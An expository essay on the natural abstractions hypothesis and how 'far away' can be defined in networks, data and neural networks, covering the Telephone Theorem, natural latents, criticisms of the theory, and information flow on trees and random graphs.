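# Defining "far away" in data, networks and neural networks that have no spatial structure

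## Why natural abstractions need a notion of distance

The natural abstractions hypothesis is a conjecture about why different minds arrive at the same high-level concepts. John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides it into three claims. First, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information relevant far away from the system. Second, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, such as "tree" or "car". Third, a wide variety of learning systems, including artificial ones, come to use approximately the same summaries. A *natural abstraction* is a summary of this kind that many different observers or learners would reach because of the system's own structure.

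Wentworth's interest is practical. People care about trees and other people but rarely about individual atoms, so telling an AI system what people care about requires referring to high-level things. If the hypothesis is true, the system probably already has concepts for those things, and researchers could hope to find them inside it.

The hypothesis depends on what "far away" means, which Wentworth qualifies only with "in various senses". In a room, we can measure distance with a ruler. A social network, an archive of texts or the inside of a neural network has no ready-made measure of distance, so somebody has to construct one before the hypothesis has a definite meaning there.

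### Abstraction as information relevant at a distance

The idea goes back to an earlier essay, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020). When someone types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages in the processor's arithmetic circuit don't affect anything more than a few microns away, except through the numbers that go in and come out. An astronomer who wants to predict the sun's path can likewise treat other stars as points with a mass.

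Wentworth turns this into a condition on probabilities. Take a collection of variables, and for each variable X fix a set of others that count as nearby. Let Y stand for everything outside that set. A function f(X) is an adequate summary of X if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

that is, if someone who knows only the summary predicts the far-away variables as well as someone who knows X in full. The best abstraction is the smallest f that passes. The nearby set is an input to this definition, and Wentworth lets it vary by application: it might come from position in space or time, or from the links in a model of which variables affect which.

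In *Public Static* (2020), Wentworth starts from a more general definition, in which an abstraction is whatever remains after discarding everything irrelevant to some chosen set of questions. Under this definition, any summary can qualify as an abstraction, because one can choose the questions afterwards to be exactly those it answers. Restricting the questions to far-away variables prevents this, because the system then determines the questions. But the restriction works only if the system also determines what counts as far, since an analyst who is free to choose the distance regains most of the freedom to choose the questions.

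### What space supplies: a gas and a chain of spins

A litre of room air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full description would list the position and velocity of each. From across the room, only a few quantities matter, such as temperature and pressure. *Kinetic theory* (2022), in the mathematics magazine Plus, points out that these can be measured without tracking individual molecules. At equilibrium they are uniform, so measuring them in one patch of air gives their values throughout the gas.

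The rest disappears because collisions amplify small errors. Hammett, in *Chaos intro billiard balls GWH*, cites a textbook exercise in which the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the universe makes the molecules' paths completely different after about 60 collisions, which takes roughly a hundredth of a microsecond in ordinary air. In Wentworth's version, balls bounce without friction in a closed box. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed, and chaos wipes out all other information about the balls' positions and motion.

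Strictly, these are two examples, the first about distant places and the second about the distant future. Something can matter for one and not the other. A handclap sends a pressure wave across a five-metre room in about 15 milliseconds, so it belongs in a summary of what matters at the far wall, but not in a summary of what matters an hour later.

A simpler system, a long row of spins, shows more exactly what spatial distance contributes. Each spin is a variable that can only be up (+1) or down (−1). The first is up or down with equal probability, and each later spin matches its left-hand neighbour with probability 0.9. *Correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation. For neighbouring spins it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and each further step along the row multiplies it by 0.8.

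Correlation can miss a relation that is not a straight line. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, X and X² have correlation zero, although X determines X² completely. *Mutual information* has no such blind spot. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

Two fair coins glued together so that they always land alike share one bit, and two separate coins share none. For the row of spins the figures are:

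| Steps apart | Correlation | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.0083 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0001 |

Position along the row orders the spins from near to far, and shared information falls steadily with distance. It also makes the interactions local, since each spin depends directly only on its neighbours. Because the row can go on forever, one can also ask what shared information remains as the distance grows without bound.

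In the row as described, distant stretches share no information. Suppose instead that nobody knows the temperature. Heat makes neighbours disagree more often, so let the chance of disagreement be 0.1 if the row is cold and 0.3 if it is hot, with hot and cold equally likely. Among 1,000 neighbouring pairs, an observer will count roughly 100 disagreements (give or take 10) if the row is cold and 300 (give or take 15) if it is hot. An observer can therefore tell from any long stretch whether the row is hot or cold. Two long stretches far apart share that one bit of information and practically nothing else. Temperature is the natural abstraction here, as it was in the gas.

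Shuffling the labels of the spins changes the names in each probability but not its value. After the shuffle, however, "further to the right" has no meaning, so the limit that singled out temperature is no longer defined. Someone who receives the shuffled data has to reconstruct the order from something other than the labels.

### Far away without a ruler

Wentworth does not think the order has to come from space. In episode 15 of AXRP (2022), Daniel Filan asked what the relevant notion of "far away" is, and Wentworth answered with nested Markov blankets in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects.

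That answer rests on *conditional independence*. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. Spins 1 and 3 in the row have a correlation of 0.64, but once spin 2 is known, spin 1 doesn't help predict spin 3. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes the region inside it independent of the region outside. Spins 4 and 6 form a blanket around spin 5. Spins 3 and 7 form a larger one, and spins 2 and 8 a larger one still. Going far away means passing outward through one blanket after another.

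Filan objected that nested blankets cannot distinguish three units of distance from ten, because one can pack them tightly or loosely. Wentworth agreed, and said the theory needs only a meaning for "far away" in the limit, not distance as such. Nested blankets give an order but no lengths, so they do not define a *metric*, the usual mathematical notion of distance. A metric must be symmetric, be zero only between identical points, and obey the triangle inequality, which means a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Straight-line distance on a map is a metric, but driving time in a city with one-way streets is not, because the trip back may take longer.

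Still, the order is not unique, even in ordinary space. Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting The Simpsons and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Blankets drawn outward along one beam preserve the cartoon, and those along the other preserve the heart rates. Wentworth accepted that different directions may yield different abstractions, and mentioned versions of the theory based instead on everything that spreads in every direction. Choosing an order is harder to avoid outside ordinary space.

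A friendship network is a *graph*, a set of nodes (people) and edges that join pairs of them (friendships). The obvious distance is *hop distance*, the smallest number of edges on a path between two nodes, so a friend's friend whom you don't know is two hops away. Suppose Ana has ten friends. One is a celebrity with 1,000 friends, including Ben. The other nine each have ten friends, who are Ana and the same nine people. Each of those nine people also has ten friends, who are Chloe and Ana's nine non-celebrity friends. Ben is then two hops from Ana, and Chloe is three. Now suppose a rumour starts with Ana, and each person who hears it passes it to one randomly chosen friend. It reaches Ben on the second step with probability 1/10 × 1/1,000, or 0.0001, and Chloe on the third with probability 9/10 × 9/10 × 1/10, or 0.081. Ben is nearer to Ana in hops, but Chloe is nearer if distance is measured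 by how likely the rumour is to arrive on those steps, since her probability is about 800 times higher.

One might measure the distance between documents by vocabulary or by date. An April 1912 newspaper report on the sinking of the Titanic shares many words with a history of the ship written a century later, but few with the grain prices printed in the same edition. The facts of the disaster may stay relevant to documents far from the report in time, while only its language and the printer's habits may stay relevant to documents far from it in vocabulary.

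The last case is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It represents each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and revises these vectors, called activations, in a series of layers. The distance between two activations could be the number of tokens between them or the angle between their vectors. The two measures can disagree. A character's name at the start and end of a long story may produce vectors that point in similar directions despite being thousands of tokens apart, while the name and the comma right after it may point in quite different directions. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), an exploratory study, already mixes measures of distance. It counts how many layers a concept takes to form, and uses closeness between word vectors in a proposed explanation of why some concepts blur again later.

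Physicists who apply their methods to neural networks also lack a ready-made notion of distance. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, notes in a summary of such work that a network's inputs are arbitrary vectors with no natural spacetime structure. The usual rule that things interact only where they meet therefore doesn't apply, so the researchers had to take their notion of locality from the mathematics of the network.

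### What critics have said

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) give the most thorough criticism in *Natural Abstractions*, a review that also supplies formal proofs for parts of the theory. They point out that Wentworth's main early result, the Telephone Theorem on what information survives a long chain of blankets, requires first choosing the blankets, and that the resulting abstraction depends on this choice. In an appendix, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, they add that the theorem does not limit the size of the surviving summary, so it cannot by itself support the claim that summaries are small.

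Wentworth's later definitions replace the blankets with redundant information, which can be recovered from many different parts of a system. For example, one can work out a gear's speed of rotation from any small patch of its metal. Chan, Lang and Jenner count this as progress, but show that the difficulty returns in the choice of parts. In their example, two particles are always either both on the left or both on the right. Each position is evidence about the other, so the system contains redundant information. That redundancy vanishes if the particles are described by their centre of mass and the gap between them, as physicists often do. Similarly, if the positions follow bell curves of equal width with correlation 0.8, they share 0.74 bits of information, while the centre and the gap share none. The current form of the theory, which Wentworth and David Lorell present in *Natural Latents*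 (2025), also applies to chosen parts of the world.

Wentworth replied that the physical world determines which variables to use. Physical influence is local, he argued, so variables that combine the states of several distant patches of space make no sense, while relabelling things within one patch is harmless. The critics remained doubtful, because describing many particles by their centre of mass and their offsets from it seems reasonable, even though it combines the states of all the particles.

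Wentworth probably has the stronger argument for gases and gears, but his reply is much weaker for systems with no spatial structure. A transformer's activations have physical locations in a chip's memory, but an engineer can move them to a different chip without changing what the network computes, so physical locality doesn't help in finding the network's concepts. Programs raise a further difficulty. Wentworth acknowledges in *Public Static* that abstractions in mathematics and programming typically have a hard boundary, with no noisy variables in between and no "far away".

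Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that the theorems concern infinite distance, whereas useful concepts belong to a middle range. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in the noise by the time one reaches another galaxy. Similarly, in the row of spins, a single spin still carries some information at five steps, but in the limit only the temperature does. Wentworth agreed entirely, and later said that the finite case had proved harder than expected. The objection means that a constructed distance has to show where to stop as well as which way is outward. The critics ask whether there are clearly separate levels at which to stop or only a smooth transition, as in the row of spins. For neural networks, the question is now a research programme. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) start from the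 view that networks organize information at many scales, following the structure of natural data, and argue that interpretability methods should take account of scale too.

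## What the theorems about distant information require

Wentworth's first general result about far-away information, *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), applies to any system in which information has to pass through many stages. Information survives in the long run only if the stages conserve it almost perfectly. The theorem is named after the party game in which people whisper a message down a line. The words are usually unrecognizable by the end, though the last listener may still guess roughly how long the message was.

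### How the proof works

The stages are nested Markov blankets M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each enclosing the one before. For example, if someone closes a box at noon and opens it an hour later, the blanket consists of the box's walls during that hour and the state of its contents at those two moments. Information can pass between the inside and the rest of the world only through these. Nested blankets form a *Markov chain*, which means that someone who knows M₂ learns nothing more about M₃ from M₁.

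Let Iₙ stand for I(M₁;Mₙ), the mutual information between the first blanket and the nth. Iₙ cannot rise with n, by the data processing inequality, because M₁ is connected to each blanket only through the one before it. Iₙ also cannot fall below zero, so it must approach a limit, provided it starts out finite.

The loss at each step is

Iₙ − Iₙ₊₁ = I(M₁; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁),

which is what someone who has already seen Mₙ₊₁ would still learn about M₁ by looking at Mₙ. All the losses together cannot exceed the initial amount, so they must shrink towards zero. If a loss is exactly zero, the two blankets lead to identical predictions about the source:

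P(M₁ | Mₙ) = P(M₁ | Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1.

When a function of one blanket always equals a function of the next, Wentworth calls the equality a deterministic constraint. For example, the length of the message satisfies such a constraint if every player in the game preserves it. Lawrence Chan later wrote a formal proof for *Natural Abstractions*.

*Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* points out that the conserved function is just P(M₁ | Mₙ), the probabilities that an observer at blanket n would give to the possible states of the source. The theorem does not guarantee that a person would recognize this function as a concept. In a comment on the 2021 essay, Leon Lang reduced the theorem to two statements. The first is that keeping the probabilities of M₁ is enough to predict M₁, and the second is that those probabilities stop changing much in the long run. He considered the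 first a tautology.

### Ten bits passed along a chain

Suppose the source is a record of ten fair coin tosses, and a line of clerks copies it. Each clerk works only from the previous clerk's copy, so each copy is a blanket. Every clerk copies the first bit correctly, but gets each of the other nine wrong with probability 0.1. Each of these nine bits behaves like a spin in the cold row, so each copying multiplies its correlation with the original by 0.8.

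| Steps | Correlation of a noisy bit with its original | Information in the nine noisy bits | Total information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 4.78 | 5.78 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.075 | 1.075 |
| 20 | 0.0115 | 0.0009 | 1.0009 |

The total approaches one bit, and the first bit of the record carries it.

The word "deterministic" needs care here because neighbouring clerks' predictions about the whole record get closer along the line but never agree exactly at any finite step. A clerk who reads a 1 in a noisy position at step 10 should give probability 0.554 that the original was also 1, and a clerk who reads a 1 there at step 11 should give 0.543. *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* warns that readers often miss this lack of exact agreement, partly because Wentworth's own later summary described all information as either perfectly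 conserved or completely lost.

*The Telephone Theorem* contains a clearer case, in which information survives although no step conserves anything exactly. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, cuts two copies of each copy, and so on. If every cut has an independent error of about 1 mm, then after ten rounds each of the 1,024 pieces is typically off by about 3.2 mm, but their average is off by only about 1 mm. Further rounds barely increase that error, because the new errors cancel better as the number of pieces grows. The average shifts by about 0.7 mm in the first round but by only 0.03 mm in the tenth. Wentworth suspected that every constraint that becomes exact only in the limit works through averaging like this, but had no proof.

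### Order without lengths

The proof confirms what Wentworth told Filan, that the theory needs no distance as such. Each blanket only has to separate the earlier ones from the later ones, however large the gaps between them. If we look only at every fifth clerk's copy, the information is 10, 1.71 and then 1.075 bits, and it still approaches one bit. Any other sequence of blankets that fits between these has the same limit.

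A rate of loss, by contrast, depends on the spacing. More than half the information is lost after two clerks, or after one if we count only every fifth clerk.

This makes the theorem easy to apply outside physical space. The chain could be snapshots of a gas at successive moments, or the layers of a simple neural network, where each layer is computed from the one before.

### What the analyst still has to choose

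The choice of nested blankets can change the answer, as it did with Filan's two antennas, though Wentworth regards the freedom to pick any nested sequence as part of the theorem's power. In Wentworth's example of a hot toaster, the blankets are layers of air, and one can estimate the toaster's temperature from the air some distance away by correcting for the air being cooler. If the kitchen is sealed and insulated, and the blankets are instead successive snapshots of the whole room, the room's total energy survives from one snapshot to the next, but after enough hours one can no longer tell whether the heat came from the toaster or the kettle.

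The limit also depends on the choice of source. It is zero if the source is only the nine noisy bits. It is also zero if the source is a single bit recording whether the first two coins matched. The clerks copy the first result perfectly, but whether the coins matched also depends on the second result, and information about the second result fades.

In a related objection, Lang pointed out that the theorem keeps the source fixed and moves the observer away, so it describes how to summarize a distant blanket to predict M₁. The natural abstractions hypothesis instead requires a summary of M₁ that predicts distant things. In the clerks' chain, the first bit serves as both summaries, but the theorem does not guarantee this in general.

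Finally, a real system has a finite number of blankets, and the last may come long before the limit is a good approximation. If the clerks make mistakes with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, the limit is still one bit, but 8.75 bits remain after 20 steps, and the total information in the noisy bits takes about 1,600 steps to fall below 0.01 bits. In a line of 20 such clerks, the one-bit summary would leave out most of what the last clerk knows about the source.

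Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest looking for plateaus instead, stretches of the chain over which the information hardly falls. Their *Overview* also sketches a newer result of Wentworth's that needs no chain. It starts with n variables that carry information about a target Y. We remove them one at a time, always choosing the variable whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss cannot exceed H(Y), the *entropy* of Y (the uncertainty about Y in bits). Some removal must therefore lose at most H(Y)/n, or 0.01 bits for a ten-bit target and 1,000 variables. At that step, removing any other variable instead would lose no more, so the variables left carry their information about Y redundantly.

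Here, the order in which variables are removed replaces the order of the blankets, and it depends on the choice of Y. If a single variable carries all the information about Y, it is removed first, and the plateau that follows is at zero.

### Natural latents: parts instead of distance

Wentworth and Lorell's later theory does without both the chain and the limit. A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that someone uses to explain observed ones, as the bias of a die explains a run of rolls. Divide a system into parts X₁, …, Xₙ. In *Natural Latents*, a latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* over those parts if it meets two conditions:

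- Mediation: the parts are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each part on its own determines Λ, so Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for every i.

Mediation prevents Λ from leaving out anything the parts share, and redundancy prevents it from including anything they don't all share.

Real systems rarely meet either condition exactly, so each condition has an error term, measured in bits. The redundancy error ε_red is an upper limit on H(Λ | Xᵢ), the uncertainty about Λ that remains once part i is known. The mediation error ε_med is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and one in which the parts are independent given Λ. This divergence measures how badly the second distribution approximates the first. With two parts, it equals I(X₁;X₂ | Λ), the information the parts still share once Λ is known.

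In the clerks' chain, let Λ be the first bit. It fits this definition when the parts are the original record and the 20th copy. Λ can be read from either record without error, so the redundancy error is zero, and the mediation error is 0.0009 bits. If the parts are the original and the first copy, the mediation error is 4.78 bits, far too large for the first bit to qualify as a natural latent. More generally, Wentworth and Lorell say that if one component of a system almost certainly stays the same for T steps while the rest gets scrambled, that component is approximately a natural latent between the start and step T.

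Their main theorem links the two conditions. Suppose Λ mediates between the parts, and Λ′ is some quantity that every part reveals. Then Λ determines Λ′, up to an error of

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

For two parts, this follows from a pair of inequalities:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁)

I(Λ′;X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is the amount that learning X₁ would remove plus the amount that would remain. Since X₂ also almost determines Λ′, X₁ can remove little uncertainty beyond what comes from the information X₁ and X₂ share, and Λ already accounts for nearly all of that information. Substituting the lower line into the upper one gives the bound. The bound also implies that two natural latents over the same parts approximately determine each other.

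In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in the first batch. The batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, mostly from cases where the coin is nearly fair. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, and a more careful calculation halves that bound.

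### How distance returns through the choice of parts

The mathematics does not require the parts to be far apart in space or time, though Wentworth and Lorell usually picture them that way. For example, rolls of a die have no near or far, because reordering the results does not change their probability (the situation de Finetti's theorem describes), yet the die's bias is approximately a natural latent over them.

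But some divisions work much better than others, and in a system with spatial structure, which ones work well depends on distance. Suppose Λ is the temperature of the row of spins that may be hot or cold, and the parts are two stretches of 1,000 neighbouring pairs. If the stretches lie side by side, the spins at the join affect each other directly, and the mediation error averages 0.32 bits. With 20 steps between the stretches, it averages 0.00005 bits. The parts must also be large enough to reveal the temperature, since one neighbouring pair removes only 0.05 bits of the one bit of uncertainty about it. In the paper's treatment of a gas, the chunks must likewise be big enough to measure and not too close together.

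We can use the definition to test a division but not to find one. The paper also assumes that two observers already agree on a way to divide what they see, and that they make the same predictions about it. In a network or a text archive, finding sufficiently large and separate parts is much the same problem as finding a distance.

### Weaker and stronger redundancy

The redundancy condition above is the strong version, in which any single part is enough to recover Λ. Weak redundancy only requires that Λ can be recovered after dropping any one part, so H(Λ | all parts except Xᵢ) has to be small. The bias of a die is weakly redundant over 1,000 rolls, because any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate, but it is not strongly redundant, because one roll reveals very little. Grouping the rolls into two batches of 500 brings it close to strong redundancy, at least if one rounds the bias sensibly.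 Grouping also tightens the error bound, which gets worse as the number of parts grows.

A variable can be weakly redundant without carrying any information about distant parts of a system. Chan, Lang and Jenner mention a system that contains every variable exactly twice. For instance, suppose someone tosses 100 coins and writes each result in two places. Erasing any one entry loses nothing, so the complete list of results is weakly redundant, and given that list the entries are trivially independent. The list therefore counts as a natural latent in the weak sense, even if the two copies of each result are side by side and have no relevance further away. Strong redundancy excludes the list because a single entry reveals only one of the 100 results.

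Another distinction is how precisely the parts must determine Λ. The version with H(Λ | Xᵢ) is called deterministic. An older, *stochastic* version requires only that once you have seen one part, the other adds almost no information about Λ. Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) uses an example from a reader. Suppose a mirror fogs up and your skin gets goose pimples at the same temperature. Once you have looked at the mirror, your skin gives no further evidence about the temperature, but you still don't know the exact temperature. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, while the deterministic one is only whether the temperature has passed the point where both change.

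Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, because a researcher can search for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. But they give a weaker guarantee that one observer can translate a concept into another observer's terms.

### A proof that failed and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable error. The exact case is easy. Their August 2025 proof of the approximate case relied on resampling, which replaces Λ with a new value drawn from its distribution given one of the parts. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) had argued that this adds little error. That October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the argument dropped a term that does not vanish when probabilities are very small.

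*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proved a substitute that also covers mediation. The substitute measures error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose square root is a metric on probability distributions, instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not even symmetric, but it did not repair the August proof.

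The bound ε_med + 2ε_red was not in doubt, because it concerns deterministic latents and does not involve resampling. *Natural Latents* had relied on the August proof only for the claim that considering only deterministic latents lost no generality.

In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, written with the help of language models and verified in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. It shows that for any two parts, some deterministic latent has a total error at most C times that of the best stochastic one. C was originally 1,771, and contributors have since lowered it to 96. Numerical searches suggest that the true value is close to 2. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a C of 96 allows the deterministic one an error of 0.096 bits, while a C of 1,771 allows 1.77 bits, which is more than the entire content of a one-bit latent such as hot or cold.

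## Distance by hops and by flow in networks

If each node in a network holds a variable, and variables affect each other directly only along edges, then the nodes exactly k hops from a chosen centre form a Markov blanket, because any influence from inside must pass through one of them to get further out. Increasing k gives a sequence of blankets, so the Telephone Theorem applies to a friendship network as it does to a row of spins. But in many networks these blankets grow much faster with distance than in a row or a room, which limits how far away anything can be and changes what can be learned from distant nodes.

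### How quickly a network runs out of distance

On a square grid, like the street corners of a planned city, 4k nodes lie exactly k hops from any given node. At 100 hops, a ring of 400 nodes encloses 19,801 others, so the ring makes up about 2% of the region.

In a random graph of a million nodes, each with three neighbours, any node has 3 others at one hop, 6 at two hops and 12 at three, and the number keeps doubling. At ten hops there are typically about 1,536 nodes, compared with 1,534 at all shorter distances combined, including the starting node. The doubling soon reaches most of the graph, so two randomly chosen nodes are typically 18 hops apart, and only about one pair in 500 is more than 21 hops apart. On a square grid of a million nodes, the average distance is 667 hops.

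An *expander* is a graph whose regions all have large boundaries. *The weak limit of Ising models on locally tree-like graphs* (Montanari, Mossel and Sly, 2009) defines this to mean that, for some constant λ > 0, every set S of up to a fixed fraction of the nodes has at least λ|S| edges leading out of it. Large random graphs with three neighbours per node are almost always expanders, but a row of spins is not, because a stretch of any length has only two edges leading out.

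Summaries in physical space can be small partly because boundaries there are small. A stretch of 1,000 spins in the cold row affects the rest of the row only through its two end spins, so two bits are enough to summarize it. A blanket of 1,536 spins, however, could carry up to 1,536 bits. Only about 20 blankets separate a node from the far side of the graph, so a theorem about the limit of infinitely many blankets is also less useful here.

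Many real networks combine short distances with tightly knit neighbourhoods, which makes them *small-world* networks. If 1,000 people form a ring and each is friends with the ten nearest, the average distance between two people is about 50 hops. Redirecting a small fraction of the friendships to random people makes the average fall steeply, towards the roughly 3 hops of a fully random network, while most of a person's friends still know each other. Among some 225,000 film actors in the Internet Movie Database in 1997, with an edge between any two who had appeared in the same film, the average distance was 3.65 hops. On average, 79% of the pairs among an actor's co-stars had also worked together, compared with 0.03% in a random graph of the same size. The actors' percentage is so high partly because everyone in a film's cast counts as a co-star of everyone else.

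Hop distance is fragile because a single added link can change it greatly. In a ring of 1,000 people who each know only their two neighbours, people on opposite sides are 500 hops apart, and a friendship between two of them reduces that to one. It also shortens the paths between people near one friend and people near the other. A link recorded by mistake in a dataset can have the same effect.

### One distant node and all of them together

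A tree is the simplest network with layers that grow exponentially. *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* (Evans, Kenyon and colleagues, 2000) studies a process in which the root is +1 or −1 with equal probability and every node has b children. Each child copies its parent's value, but with probability ε takes the opposite value instead. The correlation along one edge is θ = 1 − 2ε, and each further edge multiplies it by θ. The row of spins, read from left to right, is the case b = 1.

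In a tree where each node has b children and correlation θ with its parent, a single node k levels down has correlation θᵏ with the root, whatever the value of b. But the level as a whole keeps information about the root at every depth if bθ² is greater than 1, and loses all of it as depth goes to infinity if bθ² is less than 1.

To see where bθ² comes from, let Sₖ be the sum of all bᵏ spins at level k, and σ the root's spin. The average of σSₖ is bᵏθᵏ, because each of the bᵏ spins contributes θᵏ. The variance of Sₖ depends on how the spins at that level correlate with each other. If two of them have their nearest common ancestor j levels up, the path between them has 2j edges, so their correlation is θ²ʲ. Each spin has (b − 1)bʲ⁻¹ such partners. Adding these to the spin's own variance of 1 gives

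Var(Sₖ) = bᵏ [1 + ((b − 1)/b) Σⱼ (bθ²)ʲ], with j running from 1 to k.

The squared correlation between the sum and the root is (bᵏθᵏ)² divided by this variance:

ρₖ² = (bθ²)ᵏ / [1 + ((b − 1)/b) Σⱼ (bθ²)ʲ].

If bθ² is less than 1, the numerator shrinks to zero while the denominator stays above 1. If bθ² is greater than 1, both grow at the same rate, and ρₖ² approaches (bθ² − 1)/((b − 1)θ²). With two children per node, the numbers are:

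| Depth | Leaves | One leaf, θ = 0.8 | Sum of leaves, θ = 0.8 | One leaf, θ = 0.6 | Sum of leaves, θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.078 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.107 | 0.68 | 0.006 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.012 | 0.66 | 0.00004 | 0.025 |

For θ = 0.8, bθ² is 1.28 and the sum's correlation with the root levels off at 0.66, so the leaves carry at least 0.31 bits about the root at any depth. For θ = 0.6, bθ² is 0.72 and the correlation falls toward zero as depth increases.

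The sum is only one function of the leaves, so its failure doesn't prove that the information about the root has gone. Evans and colleagues prove that it has by comparing the tree with another in which every leaf has its own path from the root. They show that the leaves of this second tree carry at least as much information about the root. Because the paths are independent, the leaves together carry no more than the total of what they carry individually. Each leaf carries at most θ²ᵏ bits, so the whole level carries at most (bθ²)ᵏ bits. For θ = 0.6, this bound is 0.0014 bits at depth 20.

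Evans and colleagues recount that in 1975 Spitzer published an incorrect theorem implying that distant levels lose all information about the root at any noise level. Kamae published a counterexample in 1977 that used the sum of the spins, as in the calculation above. The exact threshold for trees in which every node has the same number of children remained open until 1995.

Wentworth's definition of abstraction concerns predictions about all the far-away variables together, so the decay that matters is in the information a whole level carries about the root's spin. The spin belongs in the summary for as long as the level carries that information. A rule that ignored the root's effect on any node weakly correlated with it would drop the spin after a few levels.

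### When the summary is not small

Suppose each node has 100 children, θ is still 0.8, and a distant level is split into two halves, each descended from 50 of the root's children. The halves are independent given the root's spin, and either half is enough to infer that spin with an error probability below one in a billion. The root's spin is therefore approximately a natural latent over the two halves, although its correlation with a single leaf 40 levels down is only 0.0001.

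But all the other nodes have descendants that reveal their spins too. The smallest adequate summary of the first ten levels is practically the full list of spins on the tenth, which has 99% of the nodes. As Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out, the Telephone Theorem does not rule out such large summaries. A tree like this with edges of a fixed length would soon outgrow ordinary space, because volume grows only as the cube of distance. Networks have no such restriction, so the claim that summaries are small in networks needs separate support.

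Even when information survives, summarizing it level by level can destroy what a single summary of the whole bottom level would keep. Biologists who infer an ancestor's traits from living species often use parsimony, which means choosing the history with the fewest changes. With two possible traits, one can do this by working up the tree and giving each node the majority value of its children, with a question mark for ties. Evans and colleagues note that on a tree with two children per node, this method fails at great depth once the chance of a flip reaches 12.5%. A simple majority vote over the whole bottom level keeps working up to 14.6%, which is the threshold bθ² = 1.

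When variables have more than two values, information about the root can survive even if bθ² is below 1. Suppose each node has 1,000 children and takes one of 100 colours at random, but never its parent's. Then θ is −1/99 and bθ² is only 0.10. In 99.6% of cases, though, the children use every colour except their parent's, so one can identify the parent's colour as the missing one, and then repeat this up the tree. *Broadcasting colourings on trees* (2012) gives the exact range for large trees of this kind. With d children per node, information about the root survives up to about d/ln d colours, whereas bθ² > 1 holds only up to about √d.

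Mossel and Peres (2003), in *Information Flow on Trees*, constructed a noise process for which the root is independent of the entire second level when each node has b children, but not of distant levels when each node has many more. Comparing the root with any single node two levels down, even by mutual information, would detect no relation.

Such information can be delicate, however. *Robust Reconstruction on Trees is Determined by the Second Eigenvalue* (2004) considers observers who see the bottom level only through additional noise. Let θ now be the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities. Information about the root survives any amount of this noise short of complete erasure if bθ² is greater than 1, but enough noise destroys it if bθ² is less than 1. In the colour example, an observer who misreads many leaves can no longer tell which colour is missing. Since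 a natural abstraction is supposed to be available to many observers, and real observers make errors, bθ² > 1 may be the more useful test even where it doesn't capture all the information.

### What loops change

Most networks have loops, so we can't generate their spins by copying from parent to child. Instead, we can make the probability of a whole pattern of spins proportional to a product over the edges, with a factor of 1 − ε for each edge whose ends agree and ε for each edge whose ends disagree. This defines the *Ising model*, which physicists use to describe magnets, on any graph, and it is the same as the broadcasting process when the graph is a tree.

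Gerschenfeld and Montanari (2007), in *Reconstruction for models on random graphs*, asked when all the variables at least t hops from a given node, taken together, still carry information about it as t grows. They studied large random graphs in which every node has b + 1 neighbours. Around a typical node, such a graph looks like a tree. With a million nodes and three neighbours each, there is usually no loop within eight hops. The conditions for information to survive still differ, because the tree requires bθ² > 1 while the graph requires only bθ > 1. With three neighbours per node, θ must be above 0.71 on the tree but only above 0.5 on the graph.

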